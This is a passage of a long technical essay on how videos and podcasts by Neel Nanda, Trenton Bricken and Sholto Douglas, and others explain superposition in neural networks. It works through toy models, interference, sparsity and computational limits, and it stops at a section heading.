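# How videos and podcasts explain superposition in neural networks to technical audiences

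## What superposition is

Superposition is the hypothesis that artificial neural networks represent more properties of their input than they have dimensions. A network does this by giving the properties overlapping directions, which causes some confusion between them. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Researchers there wanted to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

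*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the idea the form in which most people now meet it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, working at the AI company Anthropic and at Harvard, trained networks small enough to inspect by eye and found superposition in them. The earliest version of the idea that they know of comes from Arora and others, who suggested that the list of numbers representing an ambiguous word might be a sum of the lists for its separate senses. Toy networks show only that superposition can happen. In large language models it "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact", according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026).

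### Activation vectors and readings

For each piece of input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The length of the list is the number of dimensions, and the space of all possible lists is called activation space. *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) uses the sizes of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as its running example. In GPT-3, the vector for each token (a word or part of a word) has 12,288 entries.

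A dot product measures how much of a given direction a vector contains. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a network with two dimensions uses the direction d = (0.6, 0.8) for "this text is French" and the perpendicular direction e = (0.8, −0.6) for "this text is about music". A text that is French with strength 3 and musical with strength 2 gives the vector 3d + 2e = (3.4, 1.2). Its dot product with d is 3.4 × 0.6 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 3, and its dot product with e is 2. Both strengths are recovered exactly because perpendicular directions have a dot product of zero, so neither affects the other's reading.

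If the same network also has a third direction, f = (1, 0), for "this text is a recipe", the reading along f is 3.4 even though the text contains no recipe. The size of this false signal, called interference, depends on the cosine of the angle between the directions. For directions of length 1, the cosine equals the dot product, which is 0.6 for f and d and 0.8 for f and e. In two dimensions, no third direction can be perpendicular to both d and e, so some interference is unavoidable.

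A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has two kinds of activation vector that matter here. The first is the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as the sum of a token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from this sum with a matrix multiplication, which is a batch of dot products, and adds its result to it. The individual entries of the residual stream have no special role, because the model would compute the same outputs if one rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match.

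The second kind sits inside the MLP block, the part of each layer that multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice of nonlinear function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The values that leave this step are the neurons. Because ReLU acts on each entry separately, the entries do have special standing here, and training has some reason to line concepts up with them. (The technical term is a privileged basis.)

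These sizes already suggest that the residual stream is crowded. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In GPT-3, each block has just under 50,000 neurons. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Polysemantic neurons and the linear representation hypothesis

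If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could interpret a network by labeling its neurons. Some neurons do behave this way. InceptionV1, a closely studied image classifier, has neurons that detect curves and little else. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) relays an example from earlier work on vision, a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. In the language models that Elhage and colleagues had studied, neurons that stand for a single concept seem to be rare.

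Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, because when a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts. But polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition. In the French-and-music example, each entry of the vector mixes two concepts, yet there is no superposition because the concepts have perpendicular directions in a two-dimensional space. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a forum post that works through the paper, therefore treats polysemantic neurons as suggestive evidence of superposition, not proof.

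Describing features as directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network's activation vector can be broken down into features that can be understood separately, and each feature has a direction. The vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each scaled by the feature's strength: x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where the x's are strengths and the W's are directions. Only this sum has to be linear. The strengths themselves can depend on the input in nonlinear ways. For example, whether a text is French may be a very complicated function of its letters.

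The same forum post describes a nonlinear alternative, in which a small positive value of a single neuron means "cat" and a larger one means "dog". This encoding could pack many concepts into one direction, but the next layer could not pick out "cat" with one dot product. The main theoretical reason to expect linear representations is that a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so the next layer can use a feature in a single step if it has its own direction. The best-known empirical support is that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen".

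*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the weak claim that some features are approximately directions from the strong claim that all or nearly all of them are. The evidence just mentioned supports the weak claim, but popular accounts of superposition tend to depend on the strong one, since they describe everything the network has learned.

### What counts as a feature

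Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" but admit that they are not confident about any of them.

- **Any function of the input.** This is too loose. "Cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two, and a definition that admits every function cannot tell them apart.
- **Any property that humans can understand.** This fits the examples researchers have found, but it excludes too much. If AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, relied on some chemical structure that no chemist had yet described, that structure ought to count.
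- **Any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron.** The paper has this definition in mind throughout, though its authors call it slightly circular and warn against settling on any definition too early.

All three treat a feature as a property of the input, and none mentions directions. The linear representation hypothesis adds that networks represent these properties as directions. Many explanations combine the two ideas and say that a feature is a direction. This is harmless in the toy model, where the experimenters choose the features. In a real network, nobody has a list of the features, and a direction found by some method may or may not match a property the network uses.

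### The toy model

The experiment tests how well a small network can hold the same information as an imagined larger one with one neuron per feature. The input x is a list of n numbers, each defined to be a feature. Feature i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Features in real data also seem to be sparse. For example, most patches of an image contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

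The network then does two things:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The first line compresses the n features into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n. Column i of the matrix W is the direction assigned to feature i. The second line is meant to recover the original list. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, takes the dot product of h with each feature's direction, which is the reading described earlier. The bias b is a list of n adjustable constants, and ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. Both steps use the same matrix because Wᵀ would undo W perfectly if the columns of W were perpendicular and of length 1, and the hope is that it nearly does so when the columns are close to that.

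Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

which is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance Iᵢ and summed over features and inputs. The weights stand for the fact that some features help more than others with whatever task a network has. For telling dog breeds apart, floppy ears matter more than grass.

The paper's opening demonstration has five features (n = 5) of differing importance and two dimensions (m = 2) to represent them. When the features are dense, meaning always active, the trained network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, in two pairs, and the features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it keeps all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

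The change occurs because features collide less often as sparsity increases. With five independent features, two or more are active together on about 26% of inputs at 80% sparsity and about 8% at 90%. An arrangement that fails only when features collide therefore fails less often, while the benefit of representing each feature remains. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20.

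Sparsity alone is not enough. The team also trained a version without the final ReLU, and it always kept the m most important features and ignored the rest, however sparse the data. The loss shows why. Consider an input on which only feature i is active, with value 1. The errors on all the other features add up to

Σⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

with j running over every feature except i. If the directions of i and j have a negative dot product, the reading for j comes out negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which is the right answer. Negative interference is therefore free as long as one feature is active at a time. A slightly negative bias extends the same treatment to small positive interference, at the price of shrinking the true readings a little. Take ReLU away and interference of either sign costs something, and then it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions.

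### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features, one dimension, weights W = [1, −1] and no bias. The compressed value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the readings for the two features are h and −h.

| Input | h | Readings before ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

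When only the first feature is active, ReLU changes the second's false value of −1 to zero, and the network recovers the input exactly. It also recovers the input exactly when only the second feature is active. When both are fully active, they cancel, and the network loses both because h is zero for an input of (1, 1), just as it is for (0, 0). The error is smaller in the last row, where the network loses the weaker feature and underestimates the stronger one.

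Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active. Let p be the probability that a feature is active, so p = 1 − S, and let both features have importance 1. The opposed pair makes errors only when both features are active, and its average loss is p²/3. The obvious alternative is to keep one feature perfectly and always guess the average value of the other, which gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. The opposed pair has the lower loss when p is below 4/7. If each feature is active on one input in ten, the pair's loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for the alternative. If both features are always active, its loss rises to 0.333, four times the alternative's 0.083.

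Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks on this case at each of many settings, varying how often the features were active and how important the second one was. The network either ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or uses its only dimension for it, and the boundaries between these outcomes are fairly sharp. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case exactly without the bias and found another arrangement, in which the two weights have the same sign and nearly the same size. The network then stores something like the average of the two features. This happens when both are important and not very sparse.

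Sorensen (2024), in *Toy Models of Superposition: Simplified by Hand*, works through the arithmetic for three features in two dimensions. One feature has its own dimension, and the other two form an opposed pair. An input of (0.2, 0.8, 0.6) produces readings of (0.2, 0.2, −0.2). The first reading is exact, the second is far too low, and the third has the wrong sign. For an input of (0, 0.9, 0), ReLU changes the third reading from −0.9 to 0, so the output matches the input exactly.

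Directions at 180 degrees, with a cosine of −1, are about as far from perpendicular as directions can be. Descriptions of large networks usually stress a different arrangement, in which a great many directions are all nearly perpendicular to one another, say between 85 and 95 degrees apart (a cosine between about −0.09 and 0.09). Both arrangements count as superposition because they have more features than dimensions, which causes some interference.

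### From storage to real networks

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition, rather than only store them and read them back. They trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Without superposition, each feature needs two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As the features became sparser, a few neurons and eventually all of them served several features, and the network still produced usable approximations. These were neurons in the strict sense, since their values are the outputs of a ReLU, whereas the entries of h in the first model are more like entries of the residual stream.

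The basic results in "Toy Models of Superposition" are solid for the small models it studies. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them independently, in most cases before publication. The implications for large models are much less certain. The paper describes superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons as likely to appear there too, but is far more doubtful about the tidy geometric arrangement of features.

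Six ingredients do the work in this account, and an explanation can leave out any of them without sounding wrong.

| Ingredient | Its part in the toy model | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | Each column of W places one feature | Any way to count features against dimensions |
| Overlap | More than m columns in m dimensions cannot all be perpendicular | The extra capacity |
| Interference | Active features add false signals to the readings of others | The cost; superposition looks like free storage |
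| Sparsity | Features are rarely active together | The reason the cost is bearable |
| Nonlinear filtering | ReLU and a negative bias delete small or negative false signals | The reason a trained network would choose superposition at all |
| Importance | Errors on some features count for more | The reason some features get a clean dimension and others none |

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation vector is a sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where the next layer can also recover each feature with a dot product. Linear accessibility requires more dimensions. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (September 2026), a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number of active features. The number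 of features a network can use can therefore be smaller than the number of directions that fit in the space.

### Six explanations

Few engineers or students first learn about superposition from the paper. They are more likely to have met explanations like these six. Within months of the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recorded *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, a video in which he and Jess Smith read it together. He also discussed superposition in a two-hour interview with The Inside View and in a lecture in July 2024. In March 2024 Trenton Bricken of Anthropic and Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, discussed it in a long interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. On 31 August 2024 Grant Sanderson's mathematics channel, 3Blue1Brown, released a 23-minute animated lesson that contains two of the six explanations. In the main part, Sanderson builds a network that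 stores a single fact, and at the end he considers how many nearly perpendicular directions (85 to 95 degrees apart) fit into a space. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-models paper, spoke about superposition on the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024. On 23 December 2024 the video channel Welch Labs released *The Dark Matter of AI*, which covers the tools for extracting features from a model. The six explanations cover most of the ways technical people learn outside of papers, including close readings, conversations and animations. Three come from researchers describing their own field (Nanda, Bricken and Douglas, and Olah) and three from professional teachers (the two parts of the 3Blue1Brown lesson, and Welch Labs), so we can check whether researchers and teachers leave out different things.

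## Neel Nanda's video walkthrough and interviews

Neel Nanda knew the project behind the toy-models paper, though he did not help write it. He had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah and had co-written the group's earlier paper on transformer circuits. By the time he appeared on the podcast AXRP, he had left to do independent research and make teaching material for the field, and he was about to join DeepMind.

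### The walkthrough

The video came out on 27 December 2022 and runs for about two and a half hours. Nanda got the idea of filming a read-through from Nick Cammarata, an OpenAI researcher who had recorded himself reading a paper and playing with its interactive graphics. For his first attempt, on the transformer-circuits paper, Nanda talked into a laptop in a call booth for three hours, until 3 a.m. Viewers told him the paper had made no sense to them until they heard him explain it. He later switched to recording with a partner, partly because he puts off monologues but keeps appointments with other people.

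Nanda's two-and-a-half-hour video does not cover the whole paper. He explains on its web page that it mostly keeps to high-level ideas, and he offers a second part to go through the rest in detail.

One viewer's notes, in *Notes from the original paper*, include the point that compressing the features and reading them back are not inverse operations. For example, in the pentagon, which has five features in two dimensions, if only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The first reading is correct, and the other four are false signals. ReLU sets the two negative ones to zero, and the bias has to cancel the two positive ones.

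According to the notes, Nanda also objected to the standard view that the individual entries of the residual stream have no special role. He pointed out that computers store each entry as a separate floating-point number with its own rounding. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, the written companion to the video, he adds that Adam, a common training algorithm, also favors the existing entries. He therefore treats "privileged" as a matter of degree.

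### Two kinds of interference

Nanda gives his fullest spoken argument for why superposition works in his 2023 interview on The Inside View. He starts with rare facts, such as who Eliezer Yudkowsky (a writer on AI risk) is. Knowing this helps a language model, but a neuron reserved for him would be inactive on nearly every input. Instead, 50 neurons could each respond to Yudkowsky and to 100 other people, with a different hundred for each neuron. When Yudkowsky comes up, all 50 add to the signal for him, while only a few add to the signal for any other person.

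He then simplifies the example to two concepts, each represented by two neurons, one of which they share. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 respond to Yudkowsky, neurons 2 and 3 respond to the Eiffel Tower, and each neuron adds its value to the reading for every concept it responds to. The interview covers the first two rows below. The third follows if the shared neuron's value doubles when both concepts are present.

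| Present | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Yudkowsky reading | Eiffel Tower reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky only | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Eiffel Tower only | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both | 1, 2, 1 | 3 | 3 |

With one concept present, the model has to distinguish +2 from +1. It can do this easily by subtracting 1, applying ReLU and doubling the result, which leaves 2 unchanged and turns 1 into 0. Nanda calls this case alternating interference because only one of the overlapping features is present.

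Simultaneous interference occurs when both concepts are present. The same correction now turns each reading of 3 into 4, as if both were present at twice their strength. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that this case is harder because the network would have to treat medium and high readings as the same, but low readings as different. A single ReLU can cut off low values but can't level off high ones.

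Two concepts on three neurons are not yet superposition, which requires more concepts than neurons. If every concept gets its own pair of neurons, four neurons can hold six concepts and 100 neurons can hold 4,950. Any two concepts share at most one neuron, so when a single concept is active, its reading is 2 and every other concept's reading is 1 or 0. The correction above then recovers the active concept exactly. Two concepts active at once can again cause errors. On four neurons, the concept on neurons 1 and 2 shares nothing with the concept on 3 and 4, but together they switch on all four neurons, so all six concepts have a reading of 2, and four of those readings are false.

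How often this happens depends on how rare the features are. Suppose two independent features are each present with probability p = 0.01. Exactly one is present (the easy case) with probability 2p(1 − p) = 0.0198, and both are present (the hard case) with probability p² = 0.0001. The easy case is therefore 198 times as common as the hard one. At p = 0.1 the ratio is only 18. In the interview, Nanda gives the probability of exactly one as 2p − p², which is the probability of at least one (0.0199 at p = 0.01). The error doesn't affect his conclusion, because p² shrinks much faster than p.

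Nanda's telling of the argument leaves a gap that his paper with Gurnee fills. The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to p, since a feature only helps when it appears. If the features become half as common, the benefit and the harm from alternating interference both halve, while the harm from simultaneous interference falls to a quarter. So sparsity favors superposition only if the network can already handle alternating interference with little harm. This fits Elhage and colleagues' finding that no amount of sparsity produced superposition once they removed the final ReLU.

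The figure of p² also assumes independence, but features in real text are often correlated. If the second feature appears in 30% of the cases where the first does, both are present with probability 0.003, thirty times the figure under independence. Correlation came up in the interview when the host suggested that one neuron could safely represent both Yudkowsky and Neel Nanda, since they are never mentioned together, except perhaps on this podcast. Nanda agreed that it was a bad example and added that any example he could think of would be bad too, because naming two things together makes them co-occur.

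Elhage and colleagues tested correlated features in their toy model. When the trained networks had enough room, they put correlated features in perpendicular directions. With less room, they placed them side by side, and with even less, they merged them into one. Features that rarely occur together overlapped instead, usually with negative interference.

### Storing features and computing them

Nanda distinguishes two things that people call superposition. In representational superposition, the network stores features it has already computed in a smaller number of dimensions, so that a later layer can recover them. His example is GPT-2 Small, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but a residual stream of only 768 dimensions. Computational superposition means using a layer of neurons to compute more new features than the layer has neurons. For example, a model may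 combine a feature for the current token being "security" with one for the previous token being "social" to compute that the text is about social security, which makes words to do with welfare and politics more likely.

The interference between two stored features is just their dot product. When a network computes with features, they pass through a nonlinear function together, so a change in one can alter how a neuron responds to another. Nanda considers the computational case more important for reverse engineering and understands it less well. Most of the toy-models paper is about storage, and the main exception is the absolute-value experiment.

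He learned the difference partly through a mistake he describes in *200 COP in MI: Exploring Polysemanticity and Superposition*, his list of open problems. His first toy model had a ReLU on the compressed layer and none on the output. The results looked interesting, but the setup was backwards. The compressed layer only has to store features, which a ReLU interferes with, while the output needs a ReLU to remove false signals. The network got around the misplaced ReLU by learning a large positive bias that kept every hidden value above zero, where ReLU does nothing, and a large negative bias on the output to cancel it.

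### The "social security" neurons

At the time of the interview, Nanda knew of basically one real case study of superposition in language models, and he called this scarcity embarrassing. It was *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which he had supervised. Gurnee and colleagues searched for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the values of only k neurons. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature. If it needs several neurons, the network may have spread the feature across them.

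The important test for superposition used 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of their parts, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". The team collected text snippets ending in each phrase and others with only one of its words in the same position, such as "social" followed by a different word. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly. On its own, this result could suggest that the model had a "social security" neuron.

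But in a wider sample of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model fired for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". The usual shortcut of looking only at a neuron's strongest examples would have hidden this, because across 10 billion tokens, 16 of that neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe".

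The team then added up the values of three neurons from one layer, all of which respond to "social security". Each neuron also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases differ between neurons. The total was therefore higher for "social security" than for nearly every other combination of tokens in the sample. This is the +2 against +1 example in a real model, with three neurons instead of two.

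Two-word phrases are close to the best case for superposition. A token can't end both "social security" and "blood pressure", so simultaneous interference never occurs between them. Each phrase is also either present or absent, and features that vary in strength are harder to superpose. In the earlier table, Yudkowsky at half strength would give a reading of 1, the same as the false signal from the Eiffel Tower at full strength. Success with phrases is therefore little evidence of how well a network could superpose features that vary in strength or often occur together.

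Broader features showed a different pattern. Some neurons in the middle layers seemed to respond only to French text, or only to code in the programming language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the 70-million-parameter model's prediction error on French text by 8% and left other text nearly unaffected. In the largest model the increase was 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that such neurons have only one meaning, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The weights are still consistent with the examples. An idealized model of superposition predicts large input weights combined with large negative biases, and this combination was most pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

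Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition, so proving superposition would require counting the features, which nobody did. The paper argues instead that there must be more features than neurons, for example because GPT-3 probably contains information about more people than it has neurons (about five million). The team also tested the rival explanation that the features point in directions unrelated to the neurons. The 50 best single neurons detected the phrases better than the 50 best random mixtures of neurons, so individual neurons seem to matter.

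Nanda raised another problem in the interview. A classifier with access to every neuron can detect "social security" by adding up "the current token is *security*" and "the previous token was *social*", even if the model never combines them. It could detect a nonsense pair such as "social lap" the same way. Restricting the classifier to a few neurons makes this harder, and comparing real phrases with random word pairs could help check whether the model combines the words. He said the paper probably should have included this comparison.

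### Triangles and tetrahedra

Besides interference between pairs of features, even small overlaps among many features could add up. If a layer represents 1,000 independent features and each is active 1% of the time, an average of ten are active on each input. The toy networks avoided much of this interference because their features formed small groups. Features overlapped within a group but were exactly perpendicular to those in other groups.

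Elhage and colleagues studied these groups with 400 features, all equally important and equally sparse, and 30 dimensions. To measure how much room each feature gets, they divided the number of dimensions by the number of features the network had learned:

D* = m / ‖W‖²

‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of W's entries. It approximately equals the number of features learned, because a learned feature has a direction of length close to 1 and an ignored one has length close to 0. As the team increased sparsity, D* stayed at 1/2 over a wide range. At that value, 30 dimensions hold 60 features, arranged in pairs that point in opposite directions.

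An average can hide different arrangements, so they also defined a figure for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i scaled to length 1. The top measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the bottom adds up how much every feature, including i itself, lies along its direction. Take three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each has length 1, and the cosine between any two is −1/2, so each feature gets 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3 of a dimension. The values in the trained networks clustered at fractions like this one.

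| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions used | Cosines within the group | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | some positive, some negative | 3/8 |

In the interview Nanda describes nine features in six dimensions, forming three triangles in three mutually perpendicular planes. A triangle and a tetrahedron together fit seven features into five dimensions. The cosines between features in a pair, triangle or tetrahedron are all negative, so alternating interference causes no error. The pentagon and the antiprism fit more features into each dimension, but they produce some positive interference.

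After explaining the results, Nanda says he would bet that "most of this doesn't happen with real models", and calls it "too cute by half". The result he does expect to carry over is that networks use more superposition as features become rarer. In his written explainer, he says it is extremely unclear whether the shapes generalize, and that opposed pairs are the most likely to. His list of open problems includes looking for the shapes in a real residual stream, perhaps starting with tokens such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday", whose difference only matters when the next word is a day of the week.

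The bet is less at odds with the paper than it sounds, because Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that the geometry seems "too elegant to be true" and may be partly peculiar to their model. One of their experiments also gives a reason for doubt. They started with five features arranged in a regular pentagon and changed how often one of them was active. When that feature became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposed pairs and the network dropped the rare feature. Features in real text differ enormously in frequency and importance, so perfect shapes would be surprising there. Distorted versions might still exist, as Elhage and colleagues hoped.

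Nanda also told the interviewer that he would have expected the research behind this paper to fail, because the toy networks were too unlike real ones. He said its success had shown that Olah was the better researcher.

### The 2024 lecture

In *Mechanistic Interpretability: A Whirlwind Tour*, a short talk from July 2024, Nanda (2024) covers the whole field and explains superposition in a few sentences. He offers it as the best guess at why a neuron might respond to both poetry and card games, and mentions that almost perpendicular directions cause "a bit of interference". He then turns to sparse autoencoders, the tool his team was building to recover the features.

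In the lecture, Nanda leaves out most of the mechanism. He doesn't separate the two kinds of interference, distinguish storage from computation, or say that ReLU removes false signals. He mentions that most concepts are irrelevant to most inputs, but only to explain why a sparse autoencoder might find them. He doesn't say that this sparsity also makes superposition workable. Someone who heard only the lecture could reasonably conclude that high-dimensional space has plenty of room and that the network simply uses it. In the interview, Nanda explains why superposition works and when it wouldn't.

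The shorter format preserves Nanda's caveats better than his explanation of the mechanism. He calls superposition a hypothesis and says that the linear representation hypothesis has a fair amount of evidence but no proof. In the questions afterwards, he says it is "extremely plausible" that the linear hypothesis is only partly true, though he had seen no evidence of important nonlinear structure. In the two-hour format, he is more specific, identifying an experiment missing from his own paper and betting against a named result.

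It also left more room for errors, such as the slip over 2p − p², and for admitting confusion. In 2023 Nanda said that superposition was probably the field's biggest open problem and that researchers were quite confused about how models arrange features internally. By the time of the lecture, he was optimistic about sparse autoencoders but did not yet have a way to tell whether they worked. He asked for better tests of them before the field relied on them too heavily. When an audience member asked whether he had ever tried to falsify the idea that networks are understandable, he replied that this was very hard because a failure might only mean that the researchers weren't skilled enough.

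## Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas on the Dwarkesh Podcast

Four months before Nanda's lecture, Dwarkesh Patel asked the researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken what discovery would show that features are the wrong way to think about networks. The episode, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, runs for more than three hours and is mostly about how companies train language models. Superposition comes up mainly in two stretches, starting at 1:06:52 and 2:07:16, where Bricken does most of the explaining. He came to AI from neuroscience and joined Anthropic after the toy-models paper. Five months before the interview, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) had extracted features from a one-layer language model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned list.

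### Superposition as compression

The first stretch begins when Patel asks why a larger model learns more than a smaller one from the same data. Bricken gives what he calls a very naive take, that language models are "dramatically underparameterized", meaning they have far too few parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the whole internet. He says they have to compress what they learn, with noisy interference, and that a bigger model can have cleaner representations. He gives no measurements for this.

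Asked to explain superposition to the audience, Bricken says the world contains a huge number of things and most of them are rare. There is only one Dwarkesh, for example, and only one shirt like the one he is wearing. A model trained on such data learns to compress it, so a single neuron may respond to "Chinese", fish, trees and the full stops in web addresses. A sparse autoencoder can undo the compression.

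The explanation covers sparsity and interference but leaves out how a network copes with the interference. Bricken also defines sparse data as data in which any given data point rarely appears. His examples fit the toy model better than this definition does, because sparsity in the toy model means that the features are rare. A sentence may appear only once in the training data and still have very common features, such as being in English.

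He is also more certain than Nanda was. Earlier in the episode, he says it is "almost given" that the residual stream holds many things in superposition.

### Features, dimensions and parameters

According to Bricken, superposition lets a model "pack more features of the world into it than it has parameters". Elhage and colleagues claimed only that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, and Bricken and colleagues wrote "neurons", not "parameters", in their own paper. One MLP block of GPT-3 has far more parameters than neurons or dimensions.

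| Quantity | Number in one block |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the residual stream it reads from | 12,288 |
| Neurons | 49,152 |
| Weights (2 × 12,288 × 49,152) | 1,207,959,552 |

If this block represented 100,000 features, it would have about twice as many features as neurons, but still about 12,000 weights for every feature.

Bricken's version is impossible in the toy model, which always has more parameters than features. A network with n features and m dimensions has nm weights and n biases, or m + 1 parameters per feature. The pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, uses 15 parameters, and a sixth feature would add three more. Bricken was probably speaking loosely, but the number of parameters does matter because it limits how many features a network can compute.

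### Limits on computing with features

The limit comes from a counting argument, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) applies to facts. If each parameter takes up b bits, a network with W parameters has at most 2^(bW) different settings, and each setting produces one behavior. Suppose the network must be able to learn any set of answers to K questions, with V possible answers to each. There are V^K such sets, so 2^(bW) must be at least V^K, which means

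W ≥ K log₂V / b

The answers to 1,000 questions with 1,024 possible answers each contain 10,000 bits. At 16 bits per parameter, the network needs at least 625 parameters.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use similar reasoning for features. Their network receives a list of yes-or-no features, only a few of them active, and computes m′ new ones. Each new feature is the AND of a particular pair, as "social security" combines "social" and "security". The same design must work for any choice of pairs, given the right weights. They prove that the weights must contain at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits, even if the network may make some mistakes. Since n neurons feeding into n others have n² weights between them, the number of neurons must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log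 n features. They also describe a network that comes close to this limit.

Storing features without computing anything takes far fewer neurons. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, because high-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular directions (85 to 95 degrees apart, say). If the number of features grows a hundredfold, storage needs a fixed number of extra neurons, while computing needs more than ten times as many neurons as before. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

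One exception is *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), which considers a network that computes the AND of every pair of its input features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, which calculates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The paper's method needs fewer neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so it is positive only if at least two features in its subset are active. To read off the AND of a particular pair, the method averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features. All of these neurons are on if both features are active, but few are otherwise, because active features are rare.

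This takes a number of neurons that grows roughly as m^(2/3), even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. The number of weights then grows roughly as m^(4/3), while the number of pairs grows as m². For large enough m, there are more pairs than weights, as Bricken said. The counting argument doesn't rule this out, because the network always computes the same full set of pairs, so its weights don't have to encode a choice of which pairs to compute. But a later layer still needs its own weights to read any pair it uses.

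These pairs may not all count as features. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights represents every pair, so even an untrained network would have them. If a feature must be something the rest of the network uses, the limit set by the parameters applies again.

In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many dimensions it takes to read every pairwise AND from a single stored vector if the features have random directions. For a million features with ten active, their approximate formulas give between 1,400 and 2,600 dimensions, with the lower figures requiring a well-chosen bias. Even the highest figure is well below the width of GPT-3's residual stream. However, each AND has its own output unit, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs, so a network would run out of units and weights long before it ran out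 of dimensions.

All three theoretical papers study features that are either on or off. Their results are more about how requirements grow than about what a particular model needs.

### Bits per parameter

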